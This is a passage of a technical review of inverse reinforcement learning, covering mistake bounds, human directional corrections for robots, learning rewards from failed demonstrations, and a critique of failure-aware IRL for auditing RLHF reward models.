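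### How many mistakes are possible

By a standard result from linear programming, if an ellipsoid is cut through its centre, either half fits inside a new ellipsoid with at most e^(−1/(2(k+1))) times the original volume, where k is the number of weights. This limit is 85% of the original volume for two weights and about 96% for ten.

The volume cannot shrink forever, because the surviving region around θ* always contains a ball of radius ε/4. The radius is ε/4 rather than ε/2 because θ* may be at a corner of the allowed range. The starting ball has radius √k, so after M mistakes

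M / (2(k + 1)) ≤ k log(√k) − k log(ε/4),

which gives

M ≤ 2k(k + 1) log(4√k / ε).

For ten weights and a tolerance of 0.01, the bound is 220 × 7.14, or about 1,570 mistakes. Making the tolerance ten times stricter adds about 510 mistakes. The bound does not depend on the number of tasks or policies, and it holds even if an adversary chooses the tasks. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (2019) uses the same argument for rewards that vary with a known context, showing that a small ball around the true parameters is never ruled out.

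Amin, Jiang and Singh prove that an adversary can force any algorithm to make on the order of k log(1/ε) mistakes. The adversary takes the weights one at a time and offers a choice between doing nothing and one unit of that feature. It sets R so that, given everything the agent has seen, either option is equally likely to be better. The agent is therefore wrong about half the time, and each answer only halves the range for one weight. For ten weights and a tolerance of 0.01, their proof guarantees at least 12.5 mistakes on average. This is less than a hundredth of the upper bound of 1,570, so the number of mistakes actually required could be far below that bound.

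### Limiting the total loss without ruling out rewards

The mistake bound does not count losses below ε, which can recur in every task forever. Results on online inverse linear optimization bound the total loss instead. In this problem, the learner recommends an option from a menu and then sees which option an expert with fixed, unknown weights would choose, whether or not the loss was large.

*Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm whose total loss stays below 13√k for any number of menus, where k is the number of weights, and the weights and the options are vectors of length at most 1. For ten weights, this bound is about 40, and no algorithm can guarantee an expected total loss below √10, or about 3.2. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) had reached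 the same √k rate a month earlier, but with a constant of about two million and no proof that the method runs in a reasonable time.

A limit on total loss also limits the number of large mistakes. With k weights, at most 13√k/ε mistakes can have a loss above the tolerance ε. For ten weights and a tolerance of 0.01, that is about 4,100 mistakes, which is worse than the ellipsoid algorithm's limit of 1,570. For 100 weights and a tolerance of 0.1, it is 1,300, compared with about 121,000 for the ellipsoid algorithm.

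Like Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, these methods learn to act well without identifying the reward. Gupta and colleagues' method records the directions in which the learner already has information and takes smaller steps in them. It cancels an entry once the guess has moved far enough from where it was when the entry was made. They point out that none of this rules out any weights. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (2026) likewise reformulates the problem as a game about cuts but solves it without making cuts. Small errors may also continue indefinitely, and Sakaue notes that the √k bound does not imply a finite number of suboptimal recommendations.

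### Why few mistakes do not identify the reward

If the dispatcher gives the courier the same job every day, the courier can copy the first demonstration and never make another mistake, but will know no more about the dispatcher's reward than an ordinary IRL learner does after one task. If none of the jobs goes near the park, the courier learns nothing about the park's weight in the reward. A courier may therefore make few mistakes only because the tasks were similar.

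Amin, Jiang and Singh show that the reward is identified once no task could cause another mistake, however the agent breaks ties. Each weight at the centre of the ellipsoid is then within ε of the true one. After its first mistake, for example, the agent has its centre c at (−0.47, 0), while the true weights are (−0.6, −0.2). A task reward of R = −c makes it indifferent between all routes. Given a choice between the main road and a route entirely through the park, it may choose the park and lose 0.2. The same test works for any weight that is wrong by more than ε, so if no mistake is possible, no weight is that far off.

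The agent cannot check this condition because it sees only the tasks it receives. Even after a year without an objection, a task it has not received might still produce one.

### Letting the agent choose the tasks

The problem becomes much easier if the agent can design the tasks. Amin, Jiang and Singh use binary search for the case where each state has its own reward. They set the reward of one reference state to zero, which removes the arbitrary constant. In every other state, the person can stay forever or move permanently to the reference state. If the person stays, θ* + R is at least zero in that state, and if the person leaves, it is at most zero. The agent then changes R to test a new threshold.

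For a state with a true reward of −0.6, the search begins as follows.

| R | What the person does | Range left for the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leaves | −1 to 0 |
| 0.5 | Leaves | −1 to −0.5 |
| 0.75 | Stays | −0.75 to −0.5 |

After seven demonstrations, the range is about 0.016 wide, so its midpoint is within 0.01 of the true reward. The number of states makes no difference, because each demonstration covers a random choice of starting state and so narrows the range for all of them at once. An earlier version of the proof keeps R at zero and changes only the environment.

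The search is demanding for the person, who has to act optimally in artificial tasks where the two options become almost equally good. By the seventh demonstration, the options' rewards differ by less than 0.016.

Between these extremes, the agent may have to work in one fixed environment but be free to choose R. It can then identify the reward only if the available policies vary in every direction of the feature space. If some combination of features has the same total under every policy, no choice of R reveals the weight on that combination. Amin, Jiang and Singh measure the variation by subtracting the average from the policies' feature expectations and taking the smallest singular value σ of the resulting matrix. This is small if the policies barely differ in some direction. With K policies, the agent can learn every weight to within

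ε √((K − 1)/2) / σ.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.01 and there are three routes, one entirely on the main road, one entirely in alleys and one entirely in the park. Then σ is about 0.58, and the weights are accurate to within 0.017. If the last two routes instead each spend half their time in alleys, and one spends 50% of its time in the park and the other 40%, then alleys and park nearly always occur together. σ falls to about 0.05, and the weights are only guaranteed to be accurate to within 0.19. The agent would learn the combined penalty for alleys and park well, but not how to divide it between them.

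The guarantee also relies on mistakes happening. The proof makes the agent indifferent between its options and assumes it then picks the worst one. There can be an enormous number of policies, but the agent can apply the formula to a small, varied selection.

### Learning from single trajectories

The ellipsoid algorithm assumes that the person reveals the expected features of an optimal policy. A real person is more likely to watch one attempt and show one better attempt, and either attempt could be lucky or unlucky. Amin, Jiang and Singh therefore have the person judge each action instead of the total reward. An action is a mistake if taking it and then behaving optimally would earn over ε less expected reward than behaving optimally from the start.

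The person then demonstrates from the state where the mistake occurred. A demonstration from the beginning could be uninformative, because the person might never reach that state. It could also be misleading, because the person objects only to some trajectories, and on those the agent may already have earned more reward than the person will on a fresh attempt.

A single demonstration is still too noisy for a reliable cut, so the agent averages a batch of mistakes before each cut. This increases the total number of mistakes by a further factor on the order of 1/ε², where ε is the tolerance. Reducing the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 makes each batch about 100 times larger. Each demonstration also has to be long enough that later rewards don't matter. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, each demonstration needs 71 steps.

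### Corrections from people

Robot researchers have used similar cuts with real users, who need far fewer corrections than these bounds allow. In *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020), the robot plans the best motion for its current weights. A user watches and presses a key to push the robot in some direction, such as up or left. The size of the push does not matter, because the method assumes only that a small enough push in that direction would improve the motion under the user's true reward.

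This assumption gives a linear inequality on the weights. The plan is already optimal under the robot's current guess, so no small change improves it. The boundary of the inequality therefore passes through the guess, as in the ellipsoid algorithm. Jin and colleagues keep the remaining region instead of enclosing it in an ellipsoid, so weights that a correction rules out never return. Their next guess is the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region. With this choice, each correction removes at least 1/k of the region's volume.

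With weights of size at most B, the volume falls to (2ε)^k or less after at most

k log(B/ε) / (−log(1 − 1/k))

corrections. For a simulated pendulum with four weights, B = 5 and ε = 0.1, this is 55. A volume of (2ε)^k is that of a cube extending ε on either side of its centre, but a long, thin region can have the same volume. The bound therefore does not guarantee that each weight is within ε of the true one.

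Jin and colleagues tested the method on 17 people in two simulated games. Participants taught a robot arm to reach around an obstacle in one game and a quadrotor to fly through a gate in the other. Each person played five rounds of each game with this method and five with an earlier method that also uses the size of each correction.

| Game | What the robot uses | Success rate | Corrections per successful round |
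|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Direction only | 97.65% | 3.66 |
| Robot arm | Direction and size | 80% | 11.21 |
| Quadrotor | Direction only | 94% | 3.27 |
| Quadrotor | Direction and size | 82% | 12.20 |

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the earlier method because the game measured the size of a correction by how long the person held down a key. A joystick might have made the size easier to control.

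The robot could need few corrections without having found the true reward. The quadrotor had seven weights, so three cuts were guaranteed to remove only 37% of the original volume. In a pendulum simulation where the researchers knew the true weights, the motion matched the desired one after about ten corrections, but the learned weights took about 20 to match the true ones. People stop correcting a robot once it does what they want, so the corrections end while many rewards still fit them.

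*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to a safety limit instead of a reward. The robot uses model predictive control (MPC), so it repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out only the first step. Each correction supplies two half-spaces. One follows from assuming that the push improves a mixture of task cost and safety, and the other from assuming that the current plan is still safe, since people usually intervene before a crash.

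The method can also detect when no limit in the starting set fits the corrections, because the guesses drift towards the edge of that set. In a test where the researchers deliberately left the true limit out of the set, the method stopped after seven corrections.

Fifteen people taught a simulated drone and a simulated robot arm to pass through narrow openings. They succeeded in 89.3% of trials in both simulations. Successful trials included an average of 15.7 corrections for the drone and 16.5 for the arm. With a real arm that had to pour water while moving, they succeeded in 84.0% of trials and made an average of 6.88 corrections.

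The drone's targets were all higher than the gate, so it usually came too close to the top edge, and most corrections happened there. The learned limit matched the top edge but not the bottom one. Xie, Zhang and colleagues expect the drone to fail if a target is below the gate. Like the courier who never goes near the park, the drone learned only about the mistakes its tasks led it to make.

Wrong corrections were the main cause of failure. In one trial, a user mistakenly pushed the drone up at the start and could not correct its motion afterwards. Once a wrong correction removes weights, later cuts cannot restore them. Averaging several corrections before each cut helps, and the researchers suggest loosening the inequality or filtering out suspicious corrections. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) makes cuts from preferences between two trajectories, and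 its guarantee that the true reward satisfies a cut likewise holds only if the preference is correct.

Methods that limit total loss can tolerate such errors more gradually. For a demonstrator whose own losses add up to Δ over T tasks, *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) proves a limit on the learner's total loss of the order of

k log T + √(Δ k log T).

If the demonstrator's losses add up to four times as much, the second term only doubles.

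## Algorithms that learn from failed demonstrations

Failed demonstrations often come as a set of recorded attempts, each labelled a failure but not paired with a better attempt. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016) showed how to learn a reward from such a set together with a set of successes. Their method starts from maximum-entropy IRL, which looks for the most random policy whose feature expectations match those of the successes.

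### Pushing the policy away from failures

The obvious extension is to require the policy's feature expectations μ_π to differ from the failures' average μ_F by some amount in every feature. This is hard to optimise because the requirement isn't linear and the policies that meet it don't form a convex set. Suppose the failed routes broke two vases on average. A policy that breaks none and a policy that breaks four both differ from this by two, but an even mixture of them breaks two on average and doesn't differ at all.

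Shiarlis and colleagues also considered adding θ·(μ_π − μ_F) to the objective and choosing the weights θ along with the policy. The learner would then have to recompute μ_π every time it updated the policy during planning. Their final version gives the difference its own variable, z = μ_π − μ_F, and penalises large θ. It maximises

(entropy of the policy) + θ·z − (λ/2)|θ|²

among policies that match the successes, μ_π = μ_E. For any z, the best θ is z/λ, and substituting it turns the last two terms into

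|μ_π − μ_F|² / (2λ).

The policy thus earns a bonus that grows with the square of its distance from the failures. The learned reward has weights w_E + w_F, where w_E comes from the successes and

w_F = (μ_π − μ_F)/λ

is the slope of the bonus. The algorithm starts with w_F = 0 and repeats five steps:

1. Find the softmax policy for the weights w_E + w_F.
2. Compute its feature expectations, once from the successes' starting states and once from the failures'.
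3. Move w_E a small step in the direction μ_E − μ_π.
4. Set w_F to (μ_π − μ_F)/λ.
5. Multiply λ by a factor below 1, unless it has reached a chosen floor.

When λ is large, the failures have little effect on the learned reward. Suppose the courier's current policy averages 3.5 packages and 0.5 broken vases, and the failed route F has features (5, 2). Then w_F is (−0.015, −0.015) when λ = 100 and (−1.5, −1.5) when λ = 1. In every round, w_F jumps to a new value while w_E changes slowly, which can make the policy oscillate, so Shiarlis and colleagues lower λ gradually.

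Starting with a large λ also guards against a worse problem, which arises because the bonus pushes the policy further in whichever direction it already differs from the failures. If an early policy broke three vases, w_F would reward breaking vases, because the demonstrations in F broke only two. By the time λ is small, the policy should resemble the successes and so differ from the failures in the right direction.

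### Why this is not a cut

The method of Shiarlis and colleagues uses failures to help select one reward, but it does not impose a failure constraint, which would remove every reward that ranks F above E. The final reward can therefore still score a failure above a success.

Once the algorithm has fully converged, the failures can affect only the parts of the reward that make no difference to behaviour from the successes' starting states. This is because the weights w_E stop changing only when the policy matches the successes, and ordinary maximum-entropy IRL stops at the same point, with a policy of the same softmax form. If w_F lowers the weight on packages by 1.5, and this changes how many packages the courier delivers, w_E has to raise it by 1.5 to compensate. But if no successful route started within reach of a vase, the successes don't determine the weight on vases, so w_F can make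 it negative. The size of that weight then depends on the floor for λ, which the user chooses.

### Experiments with simulated and real navigation

Shiarlis and colleagues first simulated a robot that crosses a grid towards a target while an obstacle moves around. They generated successful and failed demonstrations from two known reward functions and varied what each function rewarded.

| Scenario | Successes | Failures |
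|---|---|---|
| Contrasting | Reach the target, avoid the obstacle | Hit the obstacle |
| Overlapping | Reach the target, avoid the obstacle | Hit the obstacle, reach the target |
| Complementary | Reach the target | Hit the obstacle |

In all three scenarios, the method learned a policy with a higher value under the success reward than ordinary maximum-entropy IRL did. The policy also scored lower under the failure reward in the complementary scenario, where only the failed demonstrations contained information about the obstacle. In the overlapping scenario, the policy still headed for the target, even though the failed demonstrations did too.

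The method still scored higher when the successes came from 2,000 starting states and the failures from only five. That many successes should determine almost everything that affects the score. The advantage, measured after 60 iterations, may therefore come more from faster progress towards the same solution than from information that only failures could provide.

The clearest evidence about the reward itself is a plot from the contrasting scenario. Ordinary IRL learned a flat reward around the obstacle, even though the successful demonstrators avoided it. The method that used failures learned a low reward on and around the obstacle. But the main results measure the value of the learned policy, not how close the learned reward is to the true one, and very different rewards can produce equally good policies.

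A second simulation used a factory problem with 512 states, in which an agent has to shape, clean, paint and join parts. The failed demonstrations came from a reward that heavily penalised joining the parts. Here too, learning from failures raised the policy's value under the success reward and lowered it under the failure reward.

In the real-world test, an expert produced 47 successful trajectories by driving a telepresence robot towards a person while avoiding someone else in the room. For safety, the 59 failures came from a simulator, where the robot ran into people, followed them or stood too close. Nobody knew the true reward, so the researchers ran ordinary IRL on each set and treated the two learned rewards as the truth. They then generated new demonstrations from these rewards and tested both methods on them. Using failures gave a higher value under the learned "success" reward and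 about the same value under the "failure" one. This shows that the method can handle a problem with 837,808 states, but not that it recovered what the expert wanted. The researchers had not yet run a learned policy on the robot.

### Half-spaces as evidence in Bayesian IRL

The 2019 method of Xie and colleagues also applies soft pressure, but through half-spaces. It gives each reward a probability proportional to its prior probability times

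exp(α ΣQ + β ΔU).

Here ΣQ is the sum of the values of the actions in the successful demonstrations, as in ordinary Bayesian IRL. ΔU is the similarity of the learner's half-spaces to those of the successes, minus their similarity to those of the failures. The similarity of two boundaries ranges from 0 if they face opposite ways to 1 if they face the same way. A neural network learns the features at the same time, so nobody has to design them by hand.

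People used virtual reality to control a simulated robot's gripper, attempting to grasp a box 120 times and a mug 120 times. A physics engine labelled 33 of the box grasps and 44 of the mug grasps as failures. The table gives the error in reward along the learned grasps, relative to successful human grasps.

| Successes per failure | Box, ordinary Bayesian IRL | Box, with failures | Mug, ordinary Bayesian IRL | Mug, with failures |
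|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00% | 1.30% | 9.67% | 5.88% |
| 2 | 7.15% | 0.78% | 8.42% | 3.12% |
| 4 | 7.20% | 0.82% | 9.09% | 3.93% |

Ordinary Bayesian IRL had less data because it used only the successes and the total number of demonstrations was fixed. This doesn't explain the gap, since the method's error barely changed as successes rose from half to four fifths of the demonstrations. A bigger concern is that Xie and colleagues made the "true" reward highest where successful grasps ended, lower along the paths there and negative everywhere else. The experiment therefore tested how well the robot imitated successful grasps, which is easier than finding out what a person values.

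### Which part of the attempt was wrong

A failed attempt doesn't show which part of it was wrong. In the courier example, w_F put the same negative weight on packages as on broken vases, because F had more of both. Failure constraints are similarly limited because each restricts only a total. Suppose a failed route differs from E in two legs, which change the reward by x and y. The constraint requires x + y ≤ 0, so either leg could have been an improvement. If the dispatcher adds that the first leg was no worse than E's and the second no better, the range of possible directions for (x, y) shrinks from 180° to 45°. But if the dispatcher is wrong about the legs, this information can rule out the true reward.

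*Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, 2018) divides a route into stretches so that a failure can be traced to one of them. A person marks subgoals that every good route must pass through, such as the turning point before a parking space. The agent attempts one stretch at a time, and the person demonstrates only the stretches where it fails. In grid worlds and a parking simulation, this took fewer demonstration steps than full demonstrations. The learner used a neural-network version of the 2016 algorithm, but the experiments didn't test how much the failures themselves contributed.

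Language-model agents, which carry out tasks by writing text and calling software tools, have the same problem on a larger scale. A common training method gives every step of a failed attempt the same negative credit. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) points out that this also penalises retries that worked, and that failed attempts contain more retries. According to *InT* (2026), failed reasoning attempts average 10,000 to 15,000 more tokens than successful ones, and the first error can occur at many points.

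Successful attempts are easier to analyse than failed ones. *TrajEvolve* (2026) removes a step from a successful attempt and replays the rest to test whether the step was needed. In one household task, an agent spent four steps on two irrelevant drawers. The task could still be completed without those steps, so they earned no credit. The test doesn't work on failures, because an attempt that still fails after losing a step reveals little about that step. *TrajEvolve* instead trains a model on the labels from successes and uses it to find the first error in each failure. In *My FAULT* (2026), agents diagnose their own failures. Across 300 failed attempts, the step the agent penalised most matched the one a separate language model judged decisive only 82 times, which is still better than chance.

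### Labelling every moment of a failure

Recent robotics work mostly deals with the credit problem by giving each moment of a failed attempt its own number and training a neural network to predict it. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TW-CRL*, use only the time. They assume that every failure ends in a trap, a state from which success is impossible, and that later states are more likely to be traps. For an attempt of T steps, the label at step t is −w(t) in a failure and +w(t) in a success, where

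w(t) = 1 − (1 − (e^(αt) − 1)/(e^(αT) − 1))^t.

With T = 10 and α = 0.5, the labels in a failed demonstration are about −0.02 at step 2, −0.33 at step 5 and −0.97 at step 8. If a state appears equally often and at the same times in successes and failures, its labels average to zero, so the network learns not to penalize it.

In a maze with hidden traps, the method's average return was 201, compared with 114 for the best of six other methods. It learned more slowly when the researchers replaced the time weights with a constant, or left out either the successes or the failures. But the assumption about traps is doubtful for attempts that fail only because they run out of time. If a robot were one step from its goal at the deadline, its last state would get a label near −1 even though the robot had almost succeeded.

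In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) create failures with known causes. In a simulator, they shift the target of a grasp so that the gripper closes on air, or rotate the arm so that it drops the object. The reward label rises until the mistake and then falls. Leaving failures out of the training data raised the average error in predicting these labels from 0.081 to 0.131. On a real robot, adding the learned reward to the training signal raised success from six to eight out of ten trials at stacking cups, and from four to seven at putting a ball in a basket. With so few trials, the differences could be due to chance.

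The largest collection is *RoboFailAtlas* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which contains 124,354 simulated attempts at 85 tasks, of which 85,969 failed. For 29,500 attempts, an AI model marked when each failure happened, what kind it was and whether the robot recovered, and people checked samples and corrected flagged cases. The AI model's labels agreed with a human reference 82.2% of the time, while two human reviewers agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

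The learned reward is the change in predicted progress, plus a predicted success score at the end, minus penalties for predicted failures. Over an attempt, the changes in progress add up to the final progress minus the initial progress, whatever path the robot took. The penalties don't cancel this way, so they can change which policy is best.

| Training signal | Average success on five tasks |
|---|---|
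| None (starting policy) | 38.0% |
| Simulator's success signal | 40.8% |
| Learned progress and success | 40.0% |
| Learned progress, success and failure penalties | 50.6% |

Both rewards were learned from the same attempts, including the failures. The extra ten points therefore came from labeling what had gone wrong and when, not just from having failures in the data. The model with penalties was slightly worse at predicting progress.

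None of these methods searches the feasible set. The labelling rule determines the reward, including how much a dropped object is penalised relative to slow progress, and more data only makes the network fit the rule more accurately.

### When extra failures help and when they do harm

Failed demonstrations can be useful even without successful ones. Wu and Cao (2025), in *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, trained a network to recognise behaviour from failed attempts and rewarded an agent for behaving differently. On a simulated humanoid, the average return was about 5,600, against about 3,000 for the best method that used expert demonstrations. But a standard reinforcement learning algorithm did better than both versions of their method on three of the six tasks. They also warn that people disagree about what counts as a failure.

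*How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026) found that simply adding failed demonstrations to an imitation learner's data did not necessarily improve its performance and made its success rate more variable. Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, compared four sources of failures for adapting an existing reward model: guiding a robot's arm by hand, running a policy on the robot, filming a person's hands and simulating the scene. They used each adapted model to train a real robot on three tasks. Average success was 40% with the original reward model and 60% to 73.3% with the adapted ones. Guiding the arm by hand worked best but was the most expensive.

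Much of the gain came from fixing one bad reward. In the cup-stacking task, the original model gave about half credit before the robot had moved anything, because some cups were already stacked. Training on that reward cut the robot's success rate from 45% to 5%.

In tests on recorded attempts, adapting the reward model with ten policy failures per task improved it about as much as using five hand-guided failures, but using twenty policy failures made it worse than no adaptation. The experiment didn't separate the effect of the extra failures from that of the longer training that came with them. Tests on recorded attempts also poorly predicted which reward would train the best robot. Across 15 combinations of reward and task, the correlation between a reward's accuracy at ranking attempts and the robot's success was only 0.40, which is not statistically significant in a sample that small.

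## Treating a reward model's own errors as failures

In the robot experiments, a failure was a bad outcome, such as a dropped cup. *Learning from Failures*, by Patel and colleagues, proposes failure-aware IRL, in which a failure is a mistake by the learner, meaning a preference pair that the current reward model ranks in the wrong order or scores almost equally. Kim and colleagues gave their learner wrong answers as examples of failure, whereas failure-aware IRL adds no new examples and gives more weight to some of the pairs the learner already has.

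The purpose is to audit language models, which developers often train with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a reward model scores outputs and the language model learns to produce higher-scoring ones. An auditor who sees only the trained model may want to know which reward it learned from.

### How the method finds and uses failures

For each prompt, the auditor collects one output from the model before RLHF and one from the model after RLHF, and labels the second as preferred without anyone judging the individual pair.

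Suppose the reward depends on the number of insults and swear words in an output, with true weights (−0.8, −0.6). For one prompt, the original model produces one insult and the trained model produces one swear word. The difference vector, trained minus original, is (−1, 1), so the trained model's output is preferred, with a true reward 0.2 higher. If the learner's current weights are (−0.6, −0.8), it scores that output 0.2 lower than the original model's, so the pair is a failure.

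Patel and colleagues find failures in two ways. The first uses ground-truth labels. The second uses only the learner's own scores and selects the pairs with the lowest score gaps in favour of the preferred output. The second method runs for 100 rounds, with a threshold that starts high enough to count 20% of the pairs as failures. That share falls to zero by the end.

The learner then treats failures more strictly than other pairs. In the maximum-margin version, the required gap rises from M to a larger M_fail. In the maximum-entropy version, each pair has the loss

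log(1 + exp(−gap/τ)),

where τ is a temperature, and failures get either a larger weight or a lower temperature. The reward model also has a correction path for failures, alongside its main path. In the experiments, the extra weight on failures starts at 10 and decays exponentially. Shiarlis and colleagues also changed a weight λ gradually, but in their method the influence of failures grew during training, whereas here it fades.

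The ordinary maximum-entropy loss already emphasises hard pairs, and failure-aware IRL strengthens that emphasis. Patel and colleagues nonetheless criticise earlier methods for treating all pairs equally. With τ = 1, a pair influences the reward with weight 1/(1 + exp(gap)). A pair that the learner ranks correctly by 3 has a weight of about 0.05, while one that it ranks wrongly by 1 has a weight of about 0.73, or 15 times as much.

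Once the schedule leaves no pairs counted as failures, the training objective is the same as in ordinary IRL, apart from any effect of the correction path. If the loss had a single minimum and training always reached it, both methods would return the same reward. Any lasting benefit must therefore come from the correction path, from stopping early, or from the route training takes when the loss has many minima.

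### The theorem and its proof

Patel and colleagues prove that failures shrink the feasible set. For the maximum-margin version, let uᵢ be the difference vector of pair i. Ordinary IRL requires θ·uᵢ ≥ M for every pair, and failure-aware IRL raises the margin to M_fail for the failures. Any θ that meets the stricter conditions also meets the looser ones, so the new set lies inside the old one. It is strictly smaller if a raised margin excludes a θ that was previously allowed.

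For the maximum-entropy version, the feasible set contains every θ whose total loss is at most some fixed threshold η. If failures have weight w > 1, the total loss rises by

(w − 1) × (the ordinary loss on the failures),

which is never negative. Every θ that stays below the threshold with the extra weight therefore also stays below it without, and the set again shrinks or stays the same.

Measures of ambiguity such as the set's volume or its diameter (the largest distance between two of its members) cannot increase when the set shrinks. Patel and colleagues therefore conclude, as a corollary, that failure-aware IRL reduces non-identifiability, and does so strictly whenever there are nontrivial failures.

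The theorem also covers a lower temperature for failures, but that part of the proof contains an error. It assumes that lowering τ raises the loss for every gap, which is true only when the learner ranks the pair wrongly. When the gap is positive, lowering τ reduces the loss. For example, if there is a single pair whose gap equals a single weight θ, and the loss threshold is 0.5, then lowering τ from 1 to 0.5 expands the feasible set from θ ≥ 0.43 to θ ≥ 0.22.

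### Why a smaller set need not mean less ambiguity

The other two parts of the theorem are correct, but they do not show that the learner has learned anything about the reward. The original data already included the pair of the insult and the swear word, which required an insult to be at least as bad as a swear word, so labelling the pair a failure adds no new comparison. Raising its margin does not rule out any reward direction either, because the learner can meet the larger margin by scaling up the weights, as in the courier example.

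The maximum-entropy result has a similar weakness. Doubling the loss on every pair shrinks the set of rewards with a loss of at most η to those whose original loss was at most η/2, even though the data and the ranking of candidate rewards by loss are unchanged. Counting each pair twice would have the same effect.

The proof doesn't depend on the selected pairs being failures. The same inequalities would hold if the learner gave extra weight to the easiest 20% of pairs, or to a random 20%. The theorem therefore gives no reason why errors should be more informative than other pairs. The earlier result that near ties give the tightest constraints does offer one, but it concerns which comparisons to collect, and an ordinary learner already has those comparisons.

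The corollary's claim of a strict reduction is also too strong. Cutting one corner off a square reduces its area but not its diameter, because the other diagonal is intact. In the maximum-margin version without a limit on θ, a nonempty feasible set has infinite volume and diameter both before and after the margins rise.

Patel and colleagues also argue that lower variance across random seeds indicates a smaller feasible set. But a learning algorithm returns one reward from the set, and how much that reward varies across seeds depends on the algorithm. The maximum-margin rule for the delivery robot returned (0.6, 0.8) every time, even though a wide wedge of weights fitted the demonstrations.

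If θ has a limited length, larger margins do rule out more directions. In the example, suppose θ has length at most 1 and both features lower the reward. A margin of 0.1 on the pair requires an insult to be at least 1.15 times as bad as a swear word, and a margin of 0.5 requires it to be at least 2.2 times as bad. The true ratio is 1.33, so the larger margin excludes the true reward.

The stricter condition is safe only if someone knows that the true gap is at least M_fail. This is least likely for hard pairs, since a learner may score two outputs almost equally because they are almost equally good.

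### Ties and misleading labels

Another reason is that the label may point the wrong way. RLHF makes better outputs more likely, but a trained model can still produce a worse output than the original model on a given prompt. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use the standard formula for this. If training maximises reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the original model, then the trained model produces an output o with probability proportional to

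(original probability of o) × exp(R(o)/β).

Given one output from each model, the probability that o₁ rather than o₂ came from the trained model is then 1/(1 + exp(−(R(o₁) − R(o₂))/β)). This is the Bradley–Terry model, so an ordinary maximum-entropy learner with enough data can recover the reward differences without treating any pair as a failure.

Extra weight on errors can distort the learned differences in score. Suppose two outputs, A and B, are repeatedly paired, and A is the trained model's output 80% of the time. The ordinary fit gives A a lead of log 4, or about 1.39. If the learner instead gives ten times the weight to pairs it ranks wrongly, then as long as it scores A higher, the 20% of labels that favour B outweigh the 80% that favour A. This moves the learner towards a tie. A keeps a lead only if it is the preferred output more than 10 times in 11. The distortion fades as the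 extra weight decays, provided the learner has time to recover.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that wrong labels are common in public preference data, and that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. A rule that selects near ties would therefore also tend to select unreliable labels.

*RE-PO* (2025) does the opposite and gives less weight to labels to which its model assigns low probability. In one example, the prompt asked for a single number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. The response labelled as preferred began with the right number but continued with a long series of unrelated problems and solutions, some of them wrong. The method assigned this label a confidence of about 0.04. Failure-aware IRL would give this pair more weight if its own reward model scored the rejected response higher. Giving a hard pair more weight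 helps when the reward model is wrong, and giving it less helps when the label is wrong, but the reward model's score alone can't distinguish the two cases.

### The detoxification experiments

Patel and colleagues tested their method on four small language models with 135 million to 410 million parameters. They first trained each model to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. They then prompted the original and trained versions from a public collection of toxic web text, which produced 20,000 preference pairs for each model family. The learned reward was a small neural network applied to sentence embeddings, so the experiments went beyond the linear rewards in the maximum-margin theorem.

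Failure-aware IRL did better than standard IRL when the researchers used each reward to retrain the 360-million-parameter model. About 6% of the model's outputs were toxic with the failure-aware reward, compared with 9% with the standard IRL reward and 4% with the true reward, the original classifier. Failure-aware IRL closed about three fifths of the gap between standard IRL and the true reward.

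The failure-aware reward was also better at recognising toxic comments written by people. The researchers compared the self-detected maximum-entropy version with ordinary maximum-entropy IRL on 10,000 test comments. Both were right on 7,245 and both were wrong on 1,297. Only the failure-aware reward was right on 1,001, and only the ordinary reward on 457. This raises accuracy from 77.0% to 82.5%, a difference far too large to be chance for these two trained reward models. The advantage was clear for obscenity, where only the failure-aware reward was right on 496 comments and only the ordinary reward on 89, but not for threats, where the corresponding counts were 31 and 24.

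None of this shows that the learned reward is closer to the true one. Patel and colleagues measure that closeness with a distance they call STARC, where lower is better. The table also gives two classification measures, F1 and AUC, where higher is better. AUC is the probability that the reward model scores a randomly chosen good example above a randomly chosen bad one. The results are for the 410-million-parameter model.

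| Method | F1 | AUC | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 ± 0.006 | 0.894 ± 0.001 | 0.686 ± 0.002 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 ± 0.007 | 0.885 ± 0.002 | 0.709 ± 0.003 |
| Maximum margin, labelled failures | 0.749 ± 0.007 | 0.904 ± 0.002 | 0.669 ± 0.007 |
| Maximum entropy, labelled failures | 0.757 ± 0.004 | 0.909 ± 0.004 | 0.628 ± 0.016 |
| Maximum margin, self-detected failures | 0.770 ± 0.005 | 0.898 ± 0.005 | 0.850 ± 0.037 |
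| Maximum entropy, self-detected failures | 0.802 ± 0.005 | 0.922 ± 0.001 | 0.822 ± 0.011 |

STARC improves by 2% for maximum margin and 11% for maximum entropy with labelled failures, but worsens by 24% and 16% with self-detected failures. The paper's text says the self-detected version has the lowest STARC and reduces the error by up to 24%, but the only 24% change from a baseline in the table is an increase.

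The text also describes failure-aware IRL as more consistent across random seeds. Three of the four failure-aware versions do vary slightly less than their baselines in F1, but all four vary more in STARC, the measure closest to identifiability, by factors of about 3.5 to 18.

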